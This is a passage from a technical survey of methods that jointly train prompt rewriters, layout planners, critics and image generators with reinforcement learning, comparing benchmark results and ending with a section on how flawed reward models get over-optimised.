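The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) says that reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Image's GenEval score from 0.87 to 0.91 and its position score from 0.76 to 0.87. The model also has an official rewriter. For its successor, the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the generator and the rewriter as separate projects. The developers tuned the generator with GRPO on rewards for looks, fidelity to the prompt and realistic portraits. To build the rewriter, they took detailed image descriptions, removed details or made them vaguer to imitate casual users, and trained a nine-billion-parameter language model to restore the original descriptions. They then trained it further with GRPO on images from a frozen generator. The report supports both steps with sample pictures.

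In *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train both a prompt rewriter and Swift-Image, a six-billion-parameter generator. They first tune the generator with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method, then freeze it and train the rewriter with GRPO. The rewriter receives two rewards, one for the completeness and factual accuracy of the rewritten text and one for the resulting image. On Qwen-Image-Bench, which imitates professional design work, adding the rewriter raised the tuned generator's score from 51.1 to 56.3. Creative generation improved most, from 49.7 to 63.3, and technical quality least, from 51.5 to 53.7.

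*Z-Image* (2025) instead keeps the rewriter fixed and trains the generator to work with it. Alibaba's team explains that a generator with six billion parameters lacks world knowledge, so a large vision-language model rewrites the prompt to specify what to draw. Given map coordinates, for example, the rewriter can identify the place as West Lake, whereas without reasoning the coordinates appear as text in the image. The team passed the prompts through the rewriter during the generator's supervised fine-tuning, so that the generator learned to draw from the rewriter's style of text. This avoids having to train a large language model.

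| System | Generator | Rewriter | Part that adapts to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Tuned with GRPO | Trained on a frozen generator's images | Rewriter |
| Swift-Image | Tuned with DiffusionNFT | Trained on a frozen generator's images | Rewriter |
| Z-Image | Fine-tuned on rewritten prompts | Fixed | Generator |

None of the three updates both parts in the same training run.

Even a generator's official prompt rewriter can make its output worse. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) tested prompts that mention an object only to say that it is absent. Qwen-Image drew the object in 64% of cases, and in 81% after its official rewriter expanded the prompt. Ideogram's rewriter did better across the types of prompt in the study, mainly because its rewrites didn't mention the unwanted object.

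### When rewriting undoes the tuning

*PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested stacking directly. It used the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, without further training, to rephrase the test prompts without changing their meaning, then passed them to three generators. The table gives each score before and after rewriting.

| Generator | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
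| Stable Diffusion 3, untuned | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 22.30 → 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.92 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.86 | 23.33 → 23.13 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.88 → 0.77 | 0.89 → 0.86 | 23.63 → 23.21 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the tuned generators had overfitted to the wording of their training prompts. Flow-GRPO was trained on tens of thousands of sentences built from GenEval's templates, such as "a photo of a dog right of a tie". Training rewards any change to the weights that helps with those sentences, even if it works only for that phrasing. Wang and colleagues also say that such models memorise surface features of the text and do not understand the visual concepts, but their results seem to support only a weaker claim. Flow-GRPO's lead over the untuned model was 0.34 on the original prompts and 0.18 on the rewritten ones, so about half of the gain remained when the wording changed.

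The rewrites may also have caused some of the loss, since untrained rewriters improve some prompts and spoil others. A generator that already succeeds 92% of the time has few failures for better wording to fix and many successes that worse wording could undo. Flow-GRPO lost 12% of its successes. If Stable Diffusion 3 had lost the same share, its score would have dropped to 0.51, but improvements on other prompts could still have raised it to 0.63. The same rewrites could therefore help the weak generator and hurt the strong ones without any overfitting.

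Results from other generators make this a serious possibility. The same untrained rewriter lowered the score of FLUX.1-Kontext, an image editor that had not been through this kind of tuning, from 1.19 to 1.01. *MetaLogic* (2025) compared pairs of images from prompts that mean the same thing and found frequent mismatches in FLUX.1-dev and DALL-E 3. Changing only the order of the joined parts of a prompt produced mismatches in 54% of cases. Generators can therefore be sensitive to wording before reinforcement learning, and the experiment with three generators can't show how much the tuning added. It would help to test the tuned models on rewrites that people had checked for lost or added requirements.

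The untuned row is also an imperfect control because the published Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT models start from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, while the table lists its untuned model as Stable Diffusion 3.

### Too little variety within a group

Wang and colleagues' second argument for joint training is that it helps exploration. GRPO needs images that differ in reward, but newer generators produce very similar images from the same prompt. On a few sample prompts, the CLIP similarity between images from the same prompt was 0.58 to 0.72 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.92 to 0.93 for FLUX.1-dev. Wording the prompt differently for each image lowered FLUX.1-dev's similarity to about 0.85.

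The noise that Flow-GRPO adds at each step helps, but it mostly produces variations on one interpretation of the prompt. Zhang and Liu found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew a dog wearing a tie when given the prompt "a dog right of a tie". In such a case, fresh noise tends to produce more dogs wearing ties. A rewritten prompt that describes the tie hanging on a hook beside the dog could produce a different layout and give the algorithm a successful image to reinforce.

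CLIP similarity is only an indirect measure of this problem. A picture of three cups and a picture of four cups have almost identical CLIP embeddings but get different GenEval rewards, and GRPO enlarges small differences in reward when it divides by the standard deviation. The number of groups in which every image gets the same reward would be a better measure.

### PromptRL's training loop

PromptRL trains FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter generator, together with a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL as the rewriter. For each training prompt $c$, one iteration works as follows.

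1. The system sets aside two copies of the original prompt, and the rewriter writes six new versions, which makes eight texts $c'_1,\dots,c'_8$.
2. The generator draws one image $x_i$ from each text, starting from separate noise $\epsilon_i$.
3. A reward function scores all eight images. The rewriter also earns a point for putting its answer in the required format.
4. The system standardises the eight rewards as one group, which gives each sample an advantage $A_i$.
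5. The rewriter and the generator each update their own weights.

With $n=8$ samples, of which the first $m=2$ use the original wording, the two gradients are

$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}A_i\,\nabla_\phi\log q_\phi(c'_i\mid c)\Big],$$

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_i\mid c'_i,\epsilon_i)\Big].$$

The rewriter learns from the six samples whose prompts it wrote, while the generator learns from all eight. *PromptRL* uses the same advantages in the formulas for both models, but no gradient passes from the image network back into the language model. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes the rewards as backpropagated to both modules, which could wrongly suggest that such a gradient exists.

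Suppose the prompt is "a dog right of a tie", two of the rewrites produce correct images, and a correct image earns 1 point.

| Samples | Text | Reward | Advantage | Used to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Original prompt | 0 | −0.58 | Generator |
| 3–4 | Rewrites that place the tie on a hook | 1 | +1.73 | Rewriter and generator |
| 5–8 | Other rewrites | 0 | −0.58 | Rewriter and generator |

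The rewriter becomes more likely to mention a hook. The generator becomes more likely to draw the correct layout when the prompt mentions one, and less likely to draw its two failed images for the original prompt. This group contains no correct image for the original wording, so the generator can improve on that wording only through weights it uses for both wordings.

A success may also come from lucky noise rather than the wording, but the rewriter gets the full advantage either way. This luck averages out over many groups.

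As published, the algorithm passes the rewritten prompt to the reward function along with the image. This doesn't affect GenEval, which checks a fixed list of objects, but with PickScore it would let the rewriter increase its reward by changing the prompt to describe a picture that is easier to generate.

### What joint training added

The pair reached 0.97 on GenEval. Wang and colleagues compare this with Flow-GRPO's 0.92 and DiffusionNFT's 0.88, but those generators have a different base model, so the gaps are weak evidence about joint training. The table below contains only results for FLUX.1-dev. "Plain prompts" means the generator received the test prompts without rewriting.

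| What training changed | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.66 | – | – |
| Rewriter only (RePrompt) | 0.76 | – | – |
| Generator only, with twice as many images | 0.93 | 0.93 | 23.85 |
| Both, tested on plain prompts | 0.94 | 0.97 | 24.01 |
| Both, tested with the rewriter | 0.97 | 0.98 | 24.05 |

The generator-only run is the cleanest comparison because it uses the same base model and rewards. On plain GenEval prompts, the jointly trained generator scored almost the same after training on half as many images. In the training curves, the joint run also needed about 50% fewer images to reach the level where generator-only training stopped improving. Using the rewriter at test time added 0.03 to the GenEval score. On rendered text and PickScore, the jointly trained generator beat the generator-only one without the rewriter, and adding the rewriter made almost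 no difference. So most of the gain from joint training is in the generator's weights, and the rewriter contributed mainly by supplying varied prompts during training.

RePrompt is a weaker comparison because, unlike PromptRL, it did not train on GenEval's own reward. SCOPE, a rewriter whose reward was closer to GenEval's, scored 0.84 with the same generator. Weight updates therefore still lead clearly on this benchmark, but by less than the gap with RePrompt suggests.

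Counting images also understates the compute needed for joint training, because the system has to run and update a second model. The GenEval run used 200,000 images and eight H100 GPUs. Each score in the table comes from the same measure that was used as the training reward. On UnifiedReward, which was not used in training, the jointly trained pair scored 3.44, below Qwen-Image (3.53) and Z-Image (3.51), which did not have this training.

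Wang and colleagues also trained one pair on GenEval, text rendering and PickScore together. Each training prompt carried a tag for one of the three rewards, and the algorithm compared scores only within the same reward, which avoided choosing weights for scores on different scales. The combined pair scored 0.93 on GenEval, 0.96 on text rendering and 23.94 on PickScore, slightly below the three specialised pairs.

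### Why some prompts keep their original wording

An ablation varied the number of original prompts in each group of eight and then tested the generator on plain prompts.

| Original prompts per group | Position | GenEval overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The generator trained only on rewritten prompts, but it also improved on the original prompts, from 0.66 to 0.83. Much of what it learned therefore carried over to different wording, which is further evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a generator only phrasing.

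Including one original prompt per group gave worse results than including none. Wang and colleagues explain that the rewriter soon found better wordings, so the original nearly always scored below the group's average. The generator then received many negative updates for plain prompts and hardly any positive ones. With two originals, they argue, the copies compete with each other, and the better one can serve as a positive example for the generator.

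The explanation fits the drop from 0.83 to 0.77 better than the jump to 0.94. Two originals also both fall below the average when the rewrites are much better, as samples 1 and 2 do in the example with the tie. More than half of the jump comes from the position task, where the score rises from 0.37 to 0.93. Position is also the skill that appeared late and suddenly in Zhang and Liu's training runs, so a small difference in training progress between runs could produce a large difference in score. Repeating the runs with other random seeds would show how much of the pattern is due to the number of originals.

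### Editing pictures

For image editing, the rewriter receives both the source picture and the instruction, so it can turn a vague request into one that names the objects in the picture. Wang and colleagues trained the rewriter together with FLUX.1-Kontext on 60,000 edited images. The scores come from EditReward, a reward model for edits.

| Set-up | Changing attributes | Removing objects | Average |
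|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-Kontext | 1.15 | 0.55 | 1.19 |
| With an untrained rewriter | 0.48 | 0.65 | 1.01 |
| After joint training, plain instructions | 1.35 | 0.98 | 1.36 |
| After joint training, with the rewriter | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.43 |

The untrained rewriter hurt results most when the edit changed an attribute, where a short instruction usually contains everything the editor needs. After joint training, the rewriter helped most with removing objects.

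All four rows share a base model, so it doesn't explain the differences between them. But EditReward was also the training reward, and the experiment doesn't include an editor trained alone. About 70% of the gain remains without the rewriter, and training only the editor might have achieved much of that.

### A pair that works best together

Joint training made the generator good at two kinds of text, the original templates and the output of the rewriter trained with it, but not robust to wording in general. When Wang and colleagues replaced that rewriter with another language model, Qwen-3, the GenEval score fell from 0.97 to 0.88, lower than the 0.94 that the generator scored with no rewriter.

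Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because they intend the two models to be used as one system. But it is a drawback for developers who want to replace the rewriter with a newer language model, and for users who write their own long prompts or have a chatbot write them. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with several rewriters might reduce the dependence.

The rewriter is more portable than the generator. PromptRL's rewriter raised the GenEval score of SANA, another generator, from 0.62 to 0.70, and that of Stable Diffusion 3 from 0.58 to 0.77, although it wasn't trained with either. Rewriters trained specifically for these two generators reached 0.76 and 0.83, so PromptRL's rewriter achieved more than half of their gain in both cases. All of these tests used GenEval's prompts, which closely resemble the rewriter's training prompts.

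### Separate rewards for the text and the image

*Think-Then-Generate*, which trains Qwen-Image's text encoder to reason about a request and rewrite it, ends with a joint stage called Dual-GRPO. Kou and colleagues designed it to separate the contribution of the wording from that of the drawing. The encoder writes several rewrites of a request, and the image network draws several pictures from each one. With $x_{j,k}$ for the $k$-th picture from rewrite $j$, the reward for the rewrite is

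$$R_j=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_{\text{sem}}(x_{j,k},c),$$

where $R_{\text{sem}}$ measures how well a picture matches the meaning of the original request. The encoder compares this average across rewrites, while the image network compares pictures made from the same rewrite. The image network's reward also includes looks and physical plausibility.

The difference from PromptRL is easiest to see in an example with two prompt rewrites and two pictures for each rewrite. For simplicity, the rewriter and the generator use the same scores here.

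| Picture | Score | Advantage in one shared group | Image network's advantage in Dual-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite A, first | 0.9 | +1.26 | +1 |
| Rewrite A, second | 0.7 | +0.63 | −1 |
| Rewrite B, first | 0.3 | −0.63 | +1 |
| Rewrite B, second | 0.1 | −1.26 | −1 |

In a shared group, the generator gets credit for both images from rewrite A, though their high scores come mostly from the better wording. Dual-GRPO gives that credit to the encoder and trains the image network to produce the best image it can from whatever text it receives. It also averages the scores of each rewrite's images, which reduces the effect of lucky noise. This requires several images per rewrite, whereas PromptRL needs only one. Kou and colleagues used five rewrites per request to train the encoder and 16 images per prompt to train the image network.

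The joint stage raised Qwen-Image's score on the WISE knowledge benchmark by 0.05, both after supervised training and without it (from 0.65 to 0.70 without it). On T2I-ReasonBench, which covers idioms, scientific reasoning and similar tasks, accuracy rose by 6.0 points without supervised training and by 2.2 points with it. Reinforcement learning corrected some factual errors in the rewrites, such as naming dumplings as the traditional food of the Dragon Boat Festival. But Kou and colleagues did not report a run that applied reinforcement learning to only the encoder or only the image network, so most of the 0.05 gain could come from one of them.

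Other groups have applied the same pair of algorithms inside one model. *Understanding vs. Generation* (2026), for example, trains a multimodal model's written reasoning with GRPO and its denoising with Flow-GRPO. No independent group appears to have repeated PromptRL's experiments.

### Training in turn or at the same time

No published work compares PromptRL or Dual-GRPO with the most practical alternative, tuning the generator first and then training a rewriter for it. Hu and colleagues did something close to this with Swift-Image, and it worked. The rewriter learns which wordings work well with the tuned generator and which cause problems. It needs no access to the generator's gradients, and developers can replace it later without retraining the generator.

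If the rewriter and generator are trained one after the other, the generator is never trained on the rewriter's text, so in principle the rewriter has to stay close to wordings that the generator already handles. Joint training updates both together, so the generator can learn to draw from descriptions that it would previously have rendered incorrectly. It also supplies the varied prompts that appear to have halved the number of images PromptRL needed.

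A fair test would compare joint and sequential training with the same base model, reward and number of images. The sequential procedure would use half the images to tune FLUX.1-dev on plain prompts and the other half to train a rewriter for the tuned model. If that pair also came close to 0.97, updating both models at once would offer little beyond convenience. Testing each generator with a new rewriter would show which procedure leaves the generator more dependent on its original one.

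## Layout planners, image critics and models that both write and draw

PromptRL connects a language model and an image generator through the prompt and a shared reward. In other systems, a language model can plan where each object goes, or examine a finished picture and specify corrections. Some newer models generate both text and images.

### Planning the layout before drawing

RPG, short for Recaption, Plan and Generate, uses a language model to divide a prompt among regions of the picture. In *Mastering Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2024) built it with GPT-4 as the planner and SDXL as the generator, without training either.

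For "a photo of a red bench and a blue umbrella", the planner first picks out the key phrases and expands each into a fuller description. It then chooses how to split the picture and writes the split as a ratio, with commas between columns and semicolons between rows. The plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Base prompt | a photo of a red bench and a blue umbrella |
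| Split | 1,1 (one row with two equal columns) |
| Left region | a red wooden bench with a slatted back |
| Right region | an open blue umbrella resting on its handle |

At each denoising step, the network processes the current array three times, once with each text. The system shrinks the bench result to fit the left half and the umbrella result to fit the right half, and joins them into one array, $z^{\text{cat}}$. It then blends this array with the result for the base prompt:

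$$z_{t-1}=\beta\,z^{\text{base}}_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,z^{\text{cat}}_{t-1}.$$

Suppose that, for one number in the right half, the base prompt gives 0.2 and the umbrella description gives 0.8. With $\beta=0.3$ the blend is 0.62, which is closer to the umbrella description's value. The word "blue" reaches the left half mainly through the base prompt, so the colour is less likely to leak onto the bench. The next step starts from the blended array, so the two halves can adjust to each other.

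The regions tend not to fit together as one scene without the base prompt, but too much weight on it makes the generator mix up the objects again. Yang and colleagues recommend a higher base-prompt weight $\beta$ for several objects of the same kind, such as two women, and a lower one for objects with different names. For exact counts, the planner gives each object its own region, so five apples need five regions.

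On T2I-CompBench, SDXL scored 0.64 for colour and 0.20 for spatial relations, while RPG scored 0.83 and 0.45, which are large gains for a method without training. But Yang and colleagues tested RPG's parts separately only with sample pictures, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the fuller descriptions and how much from the regions. The regions should suit a prompt like "a dog right of a tie", which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tends to draw as a dog wearing a tie, because the plan would put the tie and the dog in separate halves. They probably suit a cat inside a box less well, since side-by-side rectangles can't represent that relation.

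Wu and colleagues list RPG in their survey as a textual method that uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. RPG doesn't use reinforcement learning, though, because it has no reward and no training. The textual label is debatable. GPT-4 rewrites the prompt and SDXL's weights stay fixed, but the plan also changes how SDXL turns text into a picture, which requires access to the denoising steps. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial generator could use Promptist or OPT2I but not RPG. In this respect RPG is closer to the methods that steer the picture while it forms. Sending the expanded descriptions to SDXL as one ordinary prompt would show how much of the gain comes from the text alone.

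### Critics that inspect the picture

A planner works before the image exists, so RPG has an optional second stage to correct the result. A vision-language model compares the image with the prompt and lists what to add, delete or change, and a diffusion model then repaints those areas. Yang and colleagues found that three rounds were enough in their examples.

Wen, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Compositional Text-to-image Generation with Large Vision-Language Models*, had already used a critic both to train a generator and to correct its pictures. The survey calls their method LVLM-ReFL. A language model turns the prompt into questions with known answers. For "a black dog is standing on a beach", these include which animal is in the picture and what colour the dog is. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, looks at the image and answers. The number of correct answers then weights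 the ordinary training loss on the generated image:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{ACC}(c,x)\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2\big].$$

With these two questions, a black dog gets weight 2, a white dog 1 and a white cat 0. Despite the method's name, no reward gradient passes from the critic to the generator, unlike in ReFL, because Bard's answers are text. The weights are never negative, so training never pushes the generator away from a bad image. The formula uses the number of correct answers rather than the fraction, so prompts with more questions have more influence.

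When the trained generator still makes a mistake, Bard identifies it, a segmentation model outlines the object and an inpainting model repaints it. The system corrects an object's position by removing the object and adding it elsewhere. The only numerical result is for the training stage, which raised the CLIP similarity between image and prompt from 0.3010 to 0.3032. This is weak evidence, especially as Wen and colleagues argue that CLIP similarity captures composition poorly. They support the repainting stage with example pictures and acknowledge that Bard was often inaccurate.

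Critics and image editors have improved a great deal since then. Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, dispensed with training and with the separate segmentation tool. After each picture, their critic writes an instruction and picks one of four actions:

- stop and return the picture;
- continue by editing the current picture;
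- backtrack and edit the previous picture instead;
- restart with a new picture from the original prompt and the instruction.

One of their prompts was for a lively pink flamingo dancing in a rainforest. The first picture showed the bird grazing in a field, and an edit moved it to a rainforest. The critic's next instruction was to make the flamingo more animated, which the editor interpreted as making it a cartoon. So the critic backtracked and changed the instruction to a flamingo with spread wings.

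The natural comparison is with best-of-k selection, which uses the same number of image calls for separate attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash critiqued the images and chose the best one, while a different model judged the final results. The table shows the percentage of Qwen-Image pictures that matched the prompt in every respect, on difficult prompts from the ConceptMix benchmark.

| Image calls | Separate attempts | Successive corrections |
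|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| 2 | 35.6 | 37.2 |
| 4 | 41.1 | 48.4 |
| 8 | 44.8 | 60.0 |
| 16 | 52.1 | 69.2 |

Eight corrections in a row did better than 16 separate attempts. If every prompt had a 32.3% chance of success per image, 16 independent attempts would include a correct picture 99.8% of the time. The success rate with separate attempts was only 52.1%, so either the failures were concentrated in particular prompts or Gemini often failed to choose the correct picture. Corrections help with the first problem because the generator doesn't have to get everything right at once. Jaiswal and colleagues did not report how often the 16 images included a correct one, so we can't tell how much each problem mattered.

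The improvement is larger on harder prompts. On the full ConceptMix test, combining corrections with separate attempts raised Qwen-Image's score from 92.8% to 96.5% on the simplest prompts and from 49.6% to 66.5% on the most complex. GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image also gained 8 to 11 points on the most complex prompts. On T2I-CompBench, scores improved for three-dimensional positions but not for colours and textures, where Qwen-Image already scored above 90.

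The comparison somewhat favours the critic, because its loop can use an image editor that the separate attempts lack and the budget doesn't count calls to the critic. People who compared the images side by side preferred the corrected ones 58.7% of the time. In a separate task, removing the objects from a scene one by one, people judged 43 of 56 scenes fully correct when the critic's feedback guided each new attempt, compared with 36 when the critic only picked the best of four separate attempts at each removal.

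The quality of the critic matters more than its choice of actions. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Pro as the critic raised the success rate from 69.7% to 74.0% on a sample of prompts, while using the open model Qwen3-VL-32B lowered it to 66.3%. Without backtracking and restarting, the rate was still 67.3%, so plain editing accounts for most of the successes. The critic also scored well above RPG on complex prompts, but the RPG version tested used an older Stable Diffusion model instead of Qwen-Image, so the gap is weak evidence about whether criticism works better than planning.

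This loop combines text and images more closely than RPG does, since each new instruction depends on the previous image. But it doesn't fit the survey's multimodal target, because it improves only the image and leaves both models unchanged.

### One model that writes a plan and draws it

Some models can write text and generate images, so one reward can train both skills together. *T2I-R1* and *UniGRPO* do this with GRPO.

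*T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) started from Janus-Pro, a seven-billion-parameter model that generates images the way it generates text, one token at a time, rather than by diffusion. Each image token represents a small patch of the picture. Given a prompt, the model first writes a plan, then generates image tokens from both the prompt and the plan, and a decoder turns those tokens into pixels. If the prompt asks for the flower grown in the country where Amsterdam is located, the plan can name the tulip before the model starts drawing.

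In *UniGRPO*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used Bagel, which writes text one token at a time but draws images by flow matching. They first fine-tuned Bagel on curated examples because its image quality and ability to follow instructions were limited.

| | T2I-R1 | UniGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Action while writing | Choosing the next text token | Choosing the next text token |
| Action while drawing | Choosing the next image token | Moving to the next, less noisy array |
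| Samples per prompt | 8 plans, one image each | 24 reasoning texts, one image each |
| Reward | Average of three scorers | One model that scores the match with the prompt |

T2I-R1 and UniGRPO both score the finished image and give every action in the sample the same advantage, whether the action was a word in the plan or a step in the drawing. They differ in how much each action counts. T2I-R1 averages over all the tokens in the group, so each text token has the same weight as each image token and a longer plan has more influence in total. UniGRPO averages the writing and the drawing separately and adds the two results with equal weight. If the advantage is +1.2, each token in a 100-token reasoning text contributes 0.012 under UniGRPO, while each of the three denoising steps it trains on contributes 0.4.

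Neither method separates the contributions of planning and drawing to a good picture. With one picture per plan, a useless plan gets full credit whenever the drawing succeeds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest scoring the reasoning as well. Dual-GRPO, the joint stage of *Think-Then-Generate*, separates the two contributions by drawing several pictures from each rewritten prompt.

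Their published examples show why that might be worthwhile. For a prompt about a boy holding a piece of wood while a girl draws on it, the trained model writes in its reasoning that "no alterations are necessary", before any picture exists. For a prompt about six cups in two rows, the description that follows the reasoning specifies exactly six identical cups, evenly spaced, with three in each row. Liu and colleagues describe the trained reasoning as purposeful, but in these examples the final description seems more useful.

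### Training only the writing or only the drawing

Both papers include runs that trained only one of the two stages. The first table gives the results for T2I-R1. The colour and texture scores come from T2I-CompBench, and the culture score comes from WISE, the benchmark of prompts that require knowledge. Diversity is roughly the number of distinct images among ten generated from the same prompt.

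| Trained stage | Colour | Texture | Culture | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 6.98 |
| Writing only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 8.18 |
| Drawing only | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 6.26 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 8.20 |

Training the writing helped most on cultural knowledge, where the model has to work out what to draw. It also increased diversity, because different plans lead to different pictures. Training only the drawing reduced diversity. On colour and texture, training both stages was no better than training only the more effective one. Jiang and colleagues say that joint training produced better-looking images than training the writing alone, but their only evidence is sample images.

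The drawing-only model also generated its images without a plan, so its low culture score reflects both the missing plan and the lack of training in writing one. Plans written without that training helped very little in the examples Jiang and colleagues show, partly because some left out objects from the prompt.

*UniGRPO* gives a fuller set of comparisons. Its main test is internal and uses 150 prompts with four images each, which a vision-language model checks point by point. The counting and position columns are parts of GenEval.

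| Trained stage | Writes reasoning first? | Internal test | GenEval | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, after fine-tuning | No | 0.749 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| None, after fine-tuning | Yes | 0.777 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Drawing only | No | 0.811 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Drawing only | Yes | 0.821 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Writing only | Yes | 0.808 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Both | Yes | 0.838 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

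Joint training scored highest on the internal test and on GenEval overall, but it beat the best single-stage run by only about 0.02 on each. On the internal test, training only the writing added 0.031 over the fine-tuned model that also reasons, and training only the drawing added 0.044. Training both added 0.061, less than the sum of the two, so the gains partly overlap. No people judged the images, and the differences are small enough that repeated runs would be needed to confirm the order.

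The comparison between resampling and weight updates left open whether better wording can fix layouts that the generator usually gets wrong. Training only the drawing, without reasoning, raised the position score by just 0.02. Letting the fine-tuned model reason first raised it by 0.10, and training the writing added another 0.08. Flow-GRPO's far larger gain on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium came from training on GenEval's own templates with GenEval's reward, whereas UniGRPO used general prompts and a general reward. Better wording can therefore improve positioning considerably. However, the position scores are averages per image, so they don't show whether wording helps with prompts that a generator never solves.

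Untrained reasoning also lowered the counting score from 0.83 to 0.63, much as untrained rewriters did in earlier experiments. Training the written reasoning raised the score above 0.83.

The writing-only runs may have changed the drawing too, so they are not quite equivalent to putting a rewriter in front of a frozen generator. Janus-Pro uses the same network for text and image tokens, and the part of Bagel that writes also encodes text for the part that draws. The same ambiguity arises when Qwen-Image's text encoder learns to rewrite prompts.

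Liu and colleagues also tried training the stages one after the other, first the drawing with reward gradients and then the writing with GRPO. This scored 0.799 on the internal test, below joint training. But the first step raised the fine-tuned model's score only from 0.777 to 0.780, so the lower final score reflects that step more than the order of training. A fair comparison would use Flow-GRPO for the drawing in both sequential and joint training.

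They made two changes to Flow-GRPO to prepare it for conversations with several rounds of text and images. First, they trained without classifier-free guidance, which would need extra predictions at every step. In a separate test where both models used guidance at test time, training without it worked as well as training with it, or better. Second, they penalized departures from the original model by the unweighted squared distance between velocities. This replaced the KL penalty, which weights the distance differently at different noise levels. With the KL penalty, grid-like patterns appeared in the images within 250 training steps.

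### The methods the survey marks as both textual and visual

The survey's table of methods marks LfVoid, HF-T2I and PRDP as both textual and visual. The papers support that label for only one of the three, and that method doesn't align a generator with anyone's preferences.

*Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes LfVoid, a method that makes pictures of goals for robots. For example, it edits a photograph of a dirty table to show a robot what a clean one looks like. It first tunes the generator's weights together with a special token that stands for the objects in the scene. It then adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt at each denoising step until the generator reproduces the photograph accurately, and edits the picture by changing how the image network responds to particular words. LfVoid therefore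 optimises both text vectors and image weights, but it does so to copy a photograph faithfully. Its reward trains the robot, not the generator. A classifier learns to tell 1,024 edited goal images from the robot's recent camera images, and the robot gets a higher reward when its view looks like a goal.

*Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023) describes a method that the survey calls HF-T2I. People label images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 as good or bad matches for their prompts, and a reward model learns to predict the labels. The generator then trains on images weighted by their predicted reward. The prompts never change, so the method is purely visual.

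The same is true of *PRDP* (2024). It builds on the relation behind DPO, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes out for two images of the same prompt:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x^1|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^1|c)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(x^2|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^2|c)}=\frac{R(x^1,c)-R(x^2,c)}{\beta}.$$

PRDP trains the diffusion model to minimize the squared difference between the left and right sides of the equation. If the rewards are 0.8 and 0.5 and $\beta=0.1$, the target is 3, so the probability of the first image should grow about 20 times as much as that of the second. Unlike the DPO loss, this loss sets a finite target for each pair. The prompts come from a fixed collection, and only the diffusion model changes. The survey also lists PRDP among offline methods, which learn from data collected beforehand, but PRDP generates new images from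 the current model in every round.

| Method | What it does with text | What it trains | Does a preference reward train the generator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfVoid | Learns a token and empty-prompt embeddings | Text vectors and image weights | No |
| HF-T2I | Takes prompts as input | Image weights | Yes |
| PRDP | Takes prompts as input | Image weights | Yes |

None of the three uses a preference reward to optimise text and image together, which PromptRL and UniGRPO later did. Wu and colleagues claim that multimodal methods produce more cohesive images, but their table has no clear example to support this.

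## How each kind of optimisation exploits a flawed reward

A reward model only approximates what people want, so training that raises its score can make the pictures worse. This is called reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward as hackable if some model that maximises it does worse by the true standard than the model did before training. The decline usually comes late in training. In the experiments in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the training reward and PickScore, which was not used in training, rose together at first, and then PickScore stalled or fell.

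A small scoring error can greatly change how often an image is drawn, because the ideal solution of the objective with a KL penalty multiplies each image's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$. Suppose the original generator draws two images equally often and the reward model scores the worse one 0.1 higher. With $\beta=0.04$, the ideal solution draws the worse image about 12 times as often as the better one. The same formula applies to a rewriter choosing between two wordings, with $R$ replaced by the average reward of each wording's images.

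Such errors are common. For *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images. In each pair, one image had a visible structural flaw, such as a duplicated limb, and the other did not.

| Scorer | Sound image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
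| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |

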